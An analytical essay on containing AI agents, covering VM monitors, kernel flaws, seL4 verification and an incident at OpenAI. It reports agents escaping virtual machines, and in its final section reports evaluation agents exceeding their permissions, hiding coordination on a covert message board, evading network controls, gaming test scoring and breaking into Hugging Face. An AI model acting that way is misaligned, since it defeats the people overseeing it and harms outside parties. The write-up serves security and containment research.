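According to *SideKernel* (2026), most sandboxes for coding agents, including those built into Claude Code and Codex, still depend on the host operating system's isolation features. Compatibility and easy installation on a developer's own computer are better reasons for this choice than speed, which matters little when an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

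## Firecracker: a small virtual machine monitor on a large kernel

Companies often run an agent in a microVM when they want stronger isolation than the host's own features provide. Firecracker, which E2B uses, is one of the most widely used microVM monitors. Amazon engineers wrote it because QEMU, the usual monitor on Linux, did far more than they needed. In August 2026 a security firm had the same AI agent attack both programs. That month a cloud company offered up to $1 million to anyone who could break out of its Firecracker sandboxes.

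### What Firecracker leaves out

QEMU and Firecracker both depend on KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine), the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. KVM lets the guest's code run directly on the processor and controls which parts of the host's memory the guest can use. When the guest tries to use a device, such as its disk, the processor pauses the guest and switches to KVM, which passes the request to the monitor. The monitor then does what a real device would have done. For a disk, it usually asks the host kernel to read or write a file. Then the guest continues.

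A malicious guest can therefore attack KVM, the monitor's simulated devices, or the parts of the host kernel that carry out the monitor's requests. Replacing QEMU with Firecracker makes the simulated devices much simpler but leaves KVM and the rest of the host kernel in place.

QEMU can imitate almost any computer. People use it to run Windows on Linux, test software for other types of processor and keep decades-old operating systems working. Firecracker is designed only to run many small Linux virtual machines on a shared server. Amazon built it for services such as Lambda, which runs customers' short programs on demand.

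| | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Language | mainly C | Rust |
| Lines of code, 2020 | more than 1.4 million | about 50,000 |
| Simulated devices, 2020 | more than 40 | 5 |
| Examples | disks, network cards, screens, sound cards, USB | disk, network card, a direct link to the host, a text console, part of a keyboard controller |

Amazon's engineers published the line counts in a 2020 paper on Firecracker. At that time, Firecracker also lacked a BIOS (the program that starts an ordinary PC) and could not move a running virtual machine to another host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov have since counted about 85,000 lines, although some of the increase may come from a difference in counting methods.

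Firecracker had 96% fewer lines of code than QEMU in 2020. But Amazon's engineers counted another 120,000 lines in KVM, which the guest can attack under either monitor. With KVM included, switching from QEMU to Firecracker cuts the total by 89%, from about 1.52 million lines to 170,000. The trusted computing base shrinks by a much smaller share because it includes the whole host kernel. The Linux source has about 40 million lines, though any one host uses only a fraction of them.

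### Optional features in a small program

Firecracker has had vulnerabilities of its own, including one in its support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices to a computer. Amazon's engineers left PCI out for years, then added it as an option in version 1.13. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in a database kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a memory error in that code. Someone with full control of a guest could use the error to crash the monitor and, under some further conditions, might be able to run code on the host. Hosts with the option switched off should not have been exposed.

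Another optional feature, io_uring, weakens Firecracker's protection against an attacker who has already taken over the monitor. A helper program called the jailer prepares a restricted environment, gives up its administrator rights and then starts the monitor inside it. The monitor also runs under a strict system-call filter. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026), a post on a blog about Linux isolation, points out that this filter permits io_uring, which gVisor leaves out, but can't check the individual requests that go through it.

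Amazon's engineers allowed io_uring about four years ago to support a faster way of using disks, a feature they still label a preview. Firecracker sets some limits on io_uring, but antiTree doubts that they would stop an attacker. The post doesn't describe an escape, since an attacker would first need to control the monitor. But it shows that the number of system calls a filter blocks is a poor measure of its strength. Most users would lose nothing if io_uring were removed from the permitted list.

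### One agent against QEMU and Firecracker

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test by an engineer at the security firm who had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. The engineer told the model, running as an agent, that it was in a hacking contest and had to break out of a virtual machine and read a secret file on the host, which was the engineer's own Linux computer. After each success, the engineer updated the software and tried again, and later had the agent attack Firecracker.

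| Set-up | Where the flaws were | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU as normally installed | KVM | host crashed after about an hour |
| QEMU with the latest kernel update from Debian | libslirp (two flaws) | escape |
| Minimal QEMU, built from the latest source | QEMU, libslirp and KVM (four flaws) | escape after about 12 hours |
| Firecracker | Linux kernel | host crashed, no escape |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes from QEMU, but the first attempt only crashed the host, so the agent completed two. That attempt used Januscape, a flaw researchers had made public a few weeks earlier. Januscape affects KVM on both Intel and AMD processors, according to Underhill (2026), in *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems*. Nobody had published a working exploit, so the agent wrote its own. The engineer had no doubt that the exploit would have worked after some revision. That seems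 likely given what followed, but the agent didn't demonstrate it.

The first completed escape depended on libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines a network connection. The engineer had been running it without knowing. The host used Debian 12, a version of Linux that favours stability over new releases and still included an old version of the library. One of the two flaws had a CVE number, which marks it as a known security problem. The other appeared only as a bug fix in the library's history, so a company that patches only flaws with CVE numbers would have missed it.

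For the third set-up, the engineer built QEMU with only the features the virtual machine needed and used the newest libslirp. This was a test of simplification, and the agent still escaped. It first tried to attack a print server on the host and then to exploit flaws in the processor, but neither worked. It then searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and its libraries until it had found enough flaws to escape. The agent needed very little help from the engineer, who mainly restarted the computer after crashes.

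Leaving features out did block one route. The agent found a memory error in the code that draws QEMU's screen but couldn't use it because the virtual machine had no screen. The print server had a known flaw that Debian had not yet fixed, but AppArmor, a Linux protection that limits which files a program can open, kept it from opening the files the agent needed. Both measures stopped an attack through a real flaw, and neither required anyone to find the flaw first.

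### How far to trust the comparison

The final results are weak evidence that Firecracker is harder to escape from than QEMU. The agent escaped from two of the four set-ups. If which two it escaped from was random, there would still be a 50% chance that neither used Firecracker. Trail of Bits also doesn't report how long the agent spent on Firecracker, and the engineer thinks the agent might have escaped with more time.

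The locations of the flaws are better evidence. Across the three QEMU set-ups, the agent identified 11 flaws: four in libslirp, three in QEMU, three in KVM and one in the print server. Firecracker uses neither libslirp nor any of QEMU's code, so it doesn't have the seven flaws found there. Both escapes from QEMU used at least one of those seven. Firecracker could have had other flaws in their place, but the agent didn't find any that let it escape.

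Some features of the test probably made escape easier than it would be in a well-run company. The agent started outside the virtual machine and logged in to it, because the engineer expected the machine to crash during the attempts. This let the agent continue after each crash, and may also have let it learn things about the host that it would otherwise have had to work out. The engineer accepted the risk that the agent would cheat because a person could check the final exploit. Many companies use a similar arrangement, running the program that drives an agent outside the sandbox and sending only its commands inside.

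The host was also less secure than it could have been. The engineer had switched off Linux's protections against processor flaws, but that probably didn't decide the outcome, because the agent tried to use such flaws and found them too unreliable. The old kernel mattered more. Even in the third set-up, only QEMU and libslirp were fully up to date, and newer kernels already fixed one of the four flaws used in the final escape. The other three were zero-days when the agent found them, so a fully updated host would have removed only one of the flaws, and the agent might or might not have found a replacement.

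Trail of Bits recommends Firecracker or something similar, along with faster updates, fewer privileges, active monitoring, a limit on how long agents can work, and a fresh environment for each use. The time limit would have to be short to help much, because the first crash came after an hour. A fresh virtual machine helps less if the agent keeps its notes elsewhere and can resume where it left off.

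The minimal QEMU still contained flaws that the agent needed, as we would expect from the earlier calculation about moderate cuts. Firecracker's developers cut much more, which was possible because they designed it for one job from the start.

### Vercel's $1 million challenge

A contest with cash prizes attracts many more attackers than a test by one engineer. Vercel (2026), which hosts web applications, announced such a contest for Vercel Sandbox, its service for running untrusted code, including code from AI agents. The contest ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026 and offered up to $50,000 per report and $1 million in total.

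Vercel Sandbox gives each customer's program its own Firecracker microVM on a server rented from Amazon. The program runs in a container inside the microVM, but Vercel treats the container as a convenience and relies on the microVM for security. Its engineers assume that an attacker already has full control of the guest. An entrant who escaped the container but not the microVM would earn nothing.

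To win money, entrants had to reach the host or another customer's sandbox, crash another customer's sandbox, or get past the network restrictions that Vercel enforces on the host. They also had to demonstrate the attack on a live sandbox, not just identify a flaw by reading code. A critical finding was worth at least $25,000 and a minor one as little as $1,000.

Vercel's chief technology officer had already used a freely downloadable AI model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, but it did not escape.

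The contest produced one critical finding, from Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo writes that the team found the underlying flaw within three days. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) cites a Cybersecurity News report that Vercel paid $50,000 for the finding. Yibelo's team also reported a separate way to bypass the network restrictions.

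The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main tool for analysing source code and exploring possible attacks. People chose the questions, directed the work and checked the results on real machines. The finding is therefore evidence of what skilled researchers can do with a model, but it doesn't show that an agent could have done the same alone. The Trail of Bits agent, which worked almost alone, failed to escape from Firecracker.

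### A flaw beneath the monitor

Firerun reported on 5 October that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, had first described the finding as a zero-day in KVM. Details published ten days later showed that the flaw, which Yibelo named PwnEscape, was in the host kernel's networking code. Firecracker and KVM had both worked as their developers intended. The team had deliberately looked beyond them, asking how much a guest could influence the host kernel without exploiting KVM.

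Yibelo showed three effects of the flaw, but only one on Vercel's own systems. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that code in a production sandbox could read the host's memory, about 32 bytes for each network packet it sent. Vercel confirmed this. At that rate, reading a gigabyte would take more than 30 million packets, but many encryption keys are only 32 bytes long, so even a small leak could do serious harm. Vercel said no report in the contest showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data.

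The researchers showed the other two effects only on their own machines, which they had set up to match Vercel's. There, a guest could crash the host and every sandbox on it by sending two packets. The researchers also gained administrator control of the host. Yibelo stressed that this was a laboratory result and not a claim about any company's production systems.

Blanco's *PwnEscape* (2026) reports that the laboratory machines ran both KVM and Firecracker. At that point the team had not published the full method for taking control of the host. In November it demonstrated an attack on Firecracker specifically. OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026), a Russian news item of 8 November, reports that the attack used PwnEscape to leave a Firecracker virtual machine and run code on the host with full administrator rights.

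So there is good evidence that a guest can escape from Firecracker on a host that still has the flaw. But nobody has shown this on a commercial service, and as of mid-October The Hacker News had found no sign that attackers had used the flaw. The difference between laboratory and production matters for judging how much damage the flaw did, but much less for judging the design, because the laboratory test ran the same monitor on the same kind of kernel.

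Linux's developers added a fix to the main version of the kernel on 14 October, eight weeks after the contest opened. Yibelo says that during that time Vercel acted quickly to protect its own customers and warned other affected providers. The fix adds a check in five places, and its author describes it as only a partial measure. Each provider then had to install the new kernel on its hosts. AlmaLinux, a free version of Linux for servers, had corrected kernels ready for testing on 16 October.

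According to Blanco, the kernel's maintainers rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the software company Red Hat rated it 8.8, but Ubuntu's developers rated it medium. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must already be running code inside a virtual machine, so it is less urgent for a company whose virtual machines run only its own trusted programs. An AI sandbox is built to run untrusted code, so it always meets this condition.

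### What the smaller monitor changed

Simplifying the monitor worked in both the test and the contest, but the Linux kernel beneath it is now the weakest part of the boundary. Firecracker removed the openings that the agent had used in QEMU and libslirp, and two weeks of paid attacks produced no critical finding in Firecracker's own code. Even with Firecracker in place, the agent crashed the host through the kernel, and Yibelo's team escaped through the same kernel.

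Firecracker is simpler partly because it leaves work to the host kernel. In monitors that use libslirp, this library runs in the monitor's process, parses the guest's network packets and opens ordinary connections on the guest's behalf. Firecracker has no such library and passes the packets to the host kernel, which has to process them. This removed a component in which the agent had found four flaws, but it gave a malicious guest more direct access to the kernel's networking code, which has full control of the machine. A flaw in libslirp at first gives an attacker only the rights of the monitor's process.

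Operators can make the same trade-off with QEMU by connecting it to the network in the same way, and cloud companies commonly do, which is why PwnEscape affected many other providers. Because of this trade-off, Firecracker's small line count overstates how much code Amazon's engineers removed from the guest's reach. A fair count for either program would include the kernel code that handles the rest of its work.

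That kernel still has many flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated search of Linux that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities and wrote patches for them. Running the model cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Each flaw would let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Inside a microVM, most of them would probably give an agent control of only its own guest, not a way out of Firecracker. But they suggest that a determined attacker can still expect to find flaws in the parts of the kernel that a guest can reach.

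A calculation with invented numbers shows why further work on the monitor would now bring little benefit. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of escaping through QEMU, a 5% chance of escaping through Firecracker, and in either case a separate 20% chance of escaping through the host kernel. The overall chance of an escape is

1 − (1 − chance through the monitor) × (1 − chance through the kernel)

| Change | Through the monitor | Through the kernel | Overall |
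|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Firecracker | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Firecracker, made five times safer | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| Firecracker on a kernel twice as safe | 5% | 10% | 15% |

Replacing QEMU cuts the risk by more than half. After that, even a fivefold improvement in Firecracker reduces the total risk less than halving the risk from the kernel would. This comparison treats the two risks as separate, although the longest escape in the Trail of Bits test used flaws in both the monitor and the kernel. Still, when the monitor is already much safer than the kernel, improving the kernel generally reduces risk more.

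A company can reduce its exposure to the kernel without changing the monitor. It can build the host's kernel without features that the host doesn't use. It can also leave the network card out of a virtual machine whose task needs no network, which would have blocked PwnEscape. But few coding agents could work for long without a network. The network card is one of only five devices in Firecracker's original design, and the developers included it because most programs are of little use without one.

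Another option is to accept that a guest may take over its host and to limit what an attacker gains from that. A host that runs a single agent, stores no passwords and has no connection to the model weights is much less useful to an attacker than one that many customers share. But this leaves servers partly idle, and Amazon built Firecracker to avoid that waste. A company that wants to share its hosts safely has to make the kernel more trustworthy or replace it with a much smaller one.

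## seL4: a kernel small enough to be proved correct

seL4 is an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines. In 2009 its developers, at the Australian research institute NICTA, proved that its C code does only what its specification allows. It is the best-known candidate for replacing the large kernel that let attackers past Firecracker. But the proofs leave out several things that a server for AI agents needs, and very little software runs directly on seL4.

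### What a microkernel leaves out

Linux is a monolithic kernel. Its file systems, network code and device drivers all run in the processor's privileged mode, where code can read or change anything on the machine, so a flaw in any of them can give an attacker full control. A microkernel runs only the essentials in privileged mode. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) describes seL4 as a thin wrapper around the hardware. It shares out memory and processor time, keeps programs apart, and lets one program call another if it has permission. Ordinary programs, called servers, handle files, networking and devices.

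When a program on such a system saves a file, it calls seL4 to pass a request to the file server and presents a capability, a token that lets its holder take certain actions on one particular object. seL4 checks the token, passes on the request and later returns the reply. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the file server can read or damage the files it manages, but can't reach other programs' memory, because the file server has no capabilities for that memory.

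seL4 can also run virtual machines, each with its own monitor. The monitor is an ordinary program too, with no power over other guests. An agent that took over its guest and then the monitor would have gained very little, whereas under Firecracker it could go on to attack the Linux kernel. A flaw in networking code, like PwnEscape, would also do less harm. The attacker would control the networking server, and perhaps other guests' unencrypted traffic, but not the host.

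### From specification to machine code

The proof starts with a specification, written in formal logic, of what the kernel may do in response to any request. NICTA's team proved that the C code refines this specification, which means the specification allows everything the code can do. A buffer overflow, for example, could change memory that the specification requires to stay the same, so the proof would fail for code that contained one. People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

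A compiler can introduce errors when it translates correct C code, so the team built tools that convert the C code and the compiled program into the same simplified form. Automatic solvers then check, in small chunks, that the two behave identically. These tools work for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V processors, but users of other processors have to trust the compiler.

A kernel could follow its specification and still let programs spy on each other if the specification allowed it. So the team also proved that, under the specification, a program without permission can't read another program's data (confidentiality), change that data (integrity) or block the other program's authorised use of resources (availability). *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes the complete chain of proofs. The specification keeps programs apart, the C code does only what the specification allows,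 and the compiled program does what the C code does, so the running kernel keeps programs apart.

This holds only if the system is correctly configured. If an operator gives an agent's sandbox a capability for the weight store, seL4 will let the agent read the weights.

The original proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years. It was 200,000 lines long, about 23 for each line of C, and has grown to well over a million as the developers have proved more properties. At the original rate of about 435 lines of C per person-year, verifying the 40 million lines of Linux would take more than 90,000 person-years.

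By the earlier calculation, a kernel of 10,000 lines would probably still have at least one serious flaw. seL4's small size mattered because it made the proof feasible.

### What the proofs assume

In *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 Foundation, which coordinates seL4's development, lists the conditions under which the proofs hold. The main ones are below.

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor works as its formal model predicts |
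| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a valid initial state |
| Devices with direct memory access | They are absent or never overwrite the kernel |
| Information leaks | The formal model includes every channel through which secrets could leak |

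The assembly and start-up code total about 1,540 lines. At the earlier example rate of 0.1 serious flaws per thousand lines, they would have about an 86% chance of containing none. The start-up code finishes before any agent's code runs, so an agent has little chance to attack it. The 340 lines of assembly alone would have a 97% chance of containing no serious flaws. Low-level code may well have more flaws than average, which would lower both chances.

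Devices are a bigger problem for an AI server. Disk controllers, network cards and graphics processors can read and write memory directly, without the checks that apply to programs. A faulty driver could make such a device overwrite the kernel, so the foundation says developers must verify these drivers for the proof to still hold. Many processors can limit which memory a device reaches, but someone still has to set the limits correctly.

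The foundation knows that the last assumption is false. Programs on the same processor share its caches, so one program can sometimes work out another's secrets from small delays in its own memory accesses. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover these timing channels. Closing them also requires hardware support, and the x86 and Arm processors that researchers evaluated lacked some of the necessary instructions. An agent on seL4 might therefore be able to learn another program's encryption key without exploiting a flaw in the kernel.

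The confidentiality proof also came with restrictions on how people could use the system. NICTA (2013) listed three: no direct memory access, no device interrupts and no changes to the communication channels between isolated groups of programs. Developers also had to build a fixed timetable into the kernel that set each group's share of processor time. Proofcraft (2026), which maintains and extends the proofs, changed this in June so that a running system can load a new timetable. That should help, but the restrictions would still make it awkward to run a service that starts and stops sandboxes all day.

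### Flaws since 2009

Nobody has found a functional error in seL4's verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. Over the same period, people have found defects in versions of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, including those that support several processor cores and Intel's virtualisation features. Even in verified versions, developers have found small defects in each type of unproved code, such as the start-up code. The foundation is describing its own product, but it has little reason to invent defects in the unproved parts.

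The flaws occurred in parts of seL4 that the proofs did not cover, which is good evidence that the proofs work. But running AI agents in virtual machines on ordinary servers would require both of the unverified features that the foundation names, because those servers have many cores and most have Intel-compatible processors. Proofcraft is working on a partial solution for multiple cores, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

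Nobody appears to have published the results of an AI search for vulnerabilities in seL4. Such a search would be valuable because OpenBSD, Firefox and curl also had good reputations before AI agents examined them. If the proofs are sound, agents should find no violation of the specification in the verified code, but they could find flaws in the rest.

The nearest independent test was of CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof of correctness. Researchers ran random tests on it for about six years of processor time. As the foundation reports, they found errors in the central part of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. Random tests are weaker than the AI agents of 2026, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

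### The critical flaws in Linux

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, estimated how much a microkernel would have helped against known flaws in Linux. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical (at least 9 out of 10) as of late 2017. They then imagined a bug-free program running on an seL4-based operating system with all of Linux's features. The program needed networking, file storage and a display.

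For each vulnerability, the researchers asked what an attacker could still do to that program. Two of them judged each case separately, and the third settled any disagreement. They excluded three cases that had too little information, which left 112.

| Effect of the new design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any microkernel design removes the threat | 33 | 29% |
| Only a verified microkernel removes it | 12 | 11% |
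| The attacker can only stop a service from working | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One flaw in the first group affected a driver for wireless devices. In Linux, it could give an attacker control of the kernel, but on a microkernel the attacker would control only the driver. A flaw in the second group involved memory page protection, which a microkernel has to handle itself. Moving code out of the kernel would not have helped, but a proof would have ruled out the mistake. The last group included a touchscreen driver that let an attacker replace a phone's start-up software, which runs before any kernel.

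The study's headline result is that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical. That figure includes the 43 cases in which an attacker could still steal or alter data, so the 40% that would disappear completely is a better measure of the benefit. Moving code out of the kernel accounts for nearly three-quarters of that 40%, and the proof accounts for the rest.

These are judgements about a system that doesn't exist, and Heiser, who leads work on seL4, was not neutral. *Microkernels really do improve security* (microkerneldude, 2018), a post on Heiser's blog, describes about a quarter of a century spent improving microkernels. The study's other two authors were undergraduates. The study also assumes that the program protects itself from compromised servers, for example by encrypting data before sending or storing it. The authors acknowledge that most existing programs don't do this.

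The sample is also limited. About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities have CVE numbers from 2016 or 2017, so the results partly reflect where people were looking in those years. The paper puts the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, and notes that critical ratings favour flaws that attackers can exploit over a network. An agent would attack from inside a guest, where it could reach only the kernel, its own monitor and any servers it had permission to call. The exact shares are therefore weak evidence about escapes, but they support the general point that a flaw in a driver or a file system does less damage when that code runs outside the kernel.

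### What it costs to use seL4

Developers have to supply everything that a microkernel leaves out. Heiser (2020) acknowledges that seL4 needs many more drivers, network programs and file systems, and that writing or adapting them is "significant work". He compares building directly on seL4 to programming in assembly language, and recommends the Microkit, a set of tools that hides most of the detail. But the Microkit requires developers to fix all the components and their connections in advance, which suits a car or an aircraft better than a cloud service. Genode, a more flexible alternative, has more drivers but no comparable proofs.

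Coding agents need Linux tools, so an agent on seL4 would normally work inside a virtual machine running Linux. This loses little, because microVMs already work this way. Replacing Linux on the host is harder. If seL4 lacks a driver, a company can run a second, stripped-down copy of Linux in its own virtual machine and let other programs use that copy's driver through a narrow connection. An attacker who exploits this second copy controls only its virtual machine, provided that the device can't overwrite the kernel. Drivers for graphics processors would be especially difficult.

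Speed should be a smaller problem. Microkernels switch between programs more often, because a request that Linux would handle inside the kernel goes to a separate server program. *Why change the kernel ...?* (Heiser, 2025) estimates the overhead for a busy program that makes 61,000 system calls a second. If each call needs two extra round trips between programs, and each round trip takes 1,000 processor cycles, the overhead is 122 million cycles a second, or about 4% of a 3 GHz processor core. This figure is calculated, not measured, but even several times that overhead would hardly matter to an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

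The proofs also need constant maintenance. seL4's developers accept a change to the main version only if the existing proofs still hold or somebody updates them, so major features can take years to verify. In June 2026, Proofcraft finished the main correctness proof for a version of seL4 that supports urgent and less urgent tasks on the same machine. The proof covers only RISC-V, and the company now has to adapt it for 64-bit Arm.

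Moving existing proofs to another processor is also slow. For 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft announced proofs of functional correctness in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. Developers could patch or extend an unverified kernel much faster, although slower change means fewer new flaws.

### Proofs written by AI

Much of the cost of verification comes from the human labour of writing proofs, which AI had greatly reduced by late 2026. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel with processes, files and other basic features of Unix. Unlike seL4, xv6 was not designed for verification.

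| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the first complete proof | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Length of that proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Time | about 20 person-years | 102 days |
| Compiled program | added later, for some processors | included |
| Start-up code, direct memory access and multiple cores | not included | included |
| Information leaks | added later, except timing channels | not included |

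Even if both researchers worked every day, the xv6 proof took less than 0.6 person-years. Per line of code, that is less than a twentieth of the human effort that went into the original seL4 proof. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because the seL4 team also had to show that such a proof was possible, and because it excludes the cost of running the models. The xv6 work also needed experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

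Part of the proof shows how a kernel can confine a program that nobody has examined. The processor runs ordinary programs in user mode, and the kernel controls which memory each one may use. The proof covers every instruction a program could execute next. After each instruction, either the program is still confined to its own memory, or the processor has returned control to the kernel at a fixed place, where verified code takes over. The researchers repeated this argument for each step to prove that no program can corrupt the kernel, no matter how it works or who wrote it. A more capable agent would have no advantage unless one of the proof's assumptions were false.

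The agents' work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash the kernel, and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor, on which the proof depends. The researchers fixed the model, but the error shows that a proof's assumptions need checking as well as the code. xv6 is also far from ready to replace Linux. It runs on RISC-V, which is rare in data centres, and the proof does not guarantee that one program cannot learn another's secrets.

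AI has also been used to verify software that many people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in work with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news item, explains that the researchers converted existing fuzzing tests into specifications. Fuzzing tests a library only on the inputs it tries, whereas Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

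These proofs are narrower than seL4's. They rule out failures such as memory errors in the code the tests run, but a library could pass and still return wrong results. They also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, so they don't directly cover the versions most people run. Still, one project could not have covered 123 libraries at 435 lines per person-year.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that when proofs are easy to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part. They work for a company that sells verification, but their argument is sound, because a proof covers only what its specification states. They discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model write a formal-logic description of one of Anthropic's tools for building agents. This led to 16 bug fixes but didn't establish that the tool was correct.

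AI has also made it riskier to trust the programs that check proofs. Heiser (2020) considered the correctness of seL4's proof checker, Isabelle/HOL, the least worrying of seL4's assumptions, because its small core has checked a great many proofs. But *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents found flaws in 2026 in the checker of Lean, another widely used system. Such a flaw could make the checker accept a false proof. This matters more when AI writes the proofs, because nobody reads millions of lines to see whether they make sense.

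Lean's developers responded by supplying several checkers, so users can run a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, with a researcher supervising closely. De Moura points out that errors in the compiler could still affect it, so the developers also made a version in Rust, which is unlikely to have the same errors. Nothing suggests that the flaws in Lean affect seL4, whose proofs use Isabelle/HOL.

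Researchers have started testing AI on seL4's proofs. *PROMISE* (2026) tested language models on 223 theorems from these proofs, including some about confidentiality and integrity. One obstacle is that the proofs can be slow to check, which delays the feedback an agent needs to learn from failed attempts. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that a single step in one part of the proofs takes more than a minute. A thousand attempts at such a step, one after another, would take more than 16 hours.

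No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it uses seL4 or any other verified kernel to contain its models. The xv6 result makes a kernel built for that purpose look much more affordable than it did in 2009, but a developer would also have to write or adapt drivers for its servers. The drivers would remain part of the trusted computing base until the developer verified them or reliably limited what their devices could access.

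## OpenAI's evaluation sandbox and its package server

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left their test sandboxes through a package server that the company had deliberately let them use, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Even a verified kernel would not have prevented this. The main account is a technical report by OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds detail about the agents. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research studied them during six days at OpenAI. The researchers did not check OpenAI's account of its infrastructure, so the evidence about servers and alerts comes almost entirely from the company.

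### A sandbox with a package server

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The research model carried out most of the activity.

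Each agent worked in a container inside a virtual machine, with no direct internet access. To install software, it contacted Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could fetch a package from a public registry, store a copy and pass it on to the agent. OpenAI used it partly for security, because the containers then didn't need to contact public registries themselves. Some workloads could also read web pages through a second service, WebCache.

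Many agents shared one Artifactory login. As far as METR's researchers understand, JFrog did not design Artifactory to isolate its users from one another, so agents in separate sandboxes could notice which packages others were installing.

### Two months of warnings

Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring, and OpenAI's staff saw several signs of it.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
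|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed | No known response |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another messages in Artifactory | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed some of the activity |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | No known response that day |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
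| 4–5 July | Used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working | Took the server offline and rebuilt it |

The attempt on 8 May began when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing protein database. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. None of this required a vulnerability, because the shared login let agents write files to the server.

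By 5 July, OpenAI's incident responders knew that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. The leaders of the incident response still did not know about the message board or its importance.

OpenAI's repairs were a form of simplification. Engineers removed the shared login from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions they knew about and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. But agents reached the internet again on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the server came back online. By that afternoon they had a new message board, which needed only the permissions for installing packages. As with the minimal build of QEMU, removing some functions from a large program left others that agents could exploit.

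The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents could use Artifactory to communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the model's training runs, and that some of this probing earned rewards. A flaw in a training sandbox can therefore affect a model's behavior even after engineers have fixed the flaw.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

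OpenAI's July experiments involved tens of thousands of agents, according to METR. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR's researchers think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test scored their answers.

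On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that held their containers. When the second then tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, but it got around them by exploiting Artifactory. Other agents had reached the internet the day before, so agents did not need to take over a virtual machine to do this.

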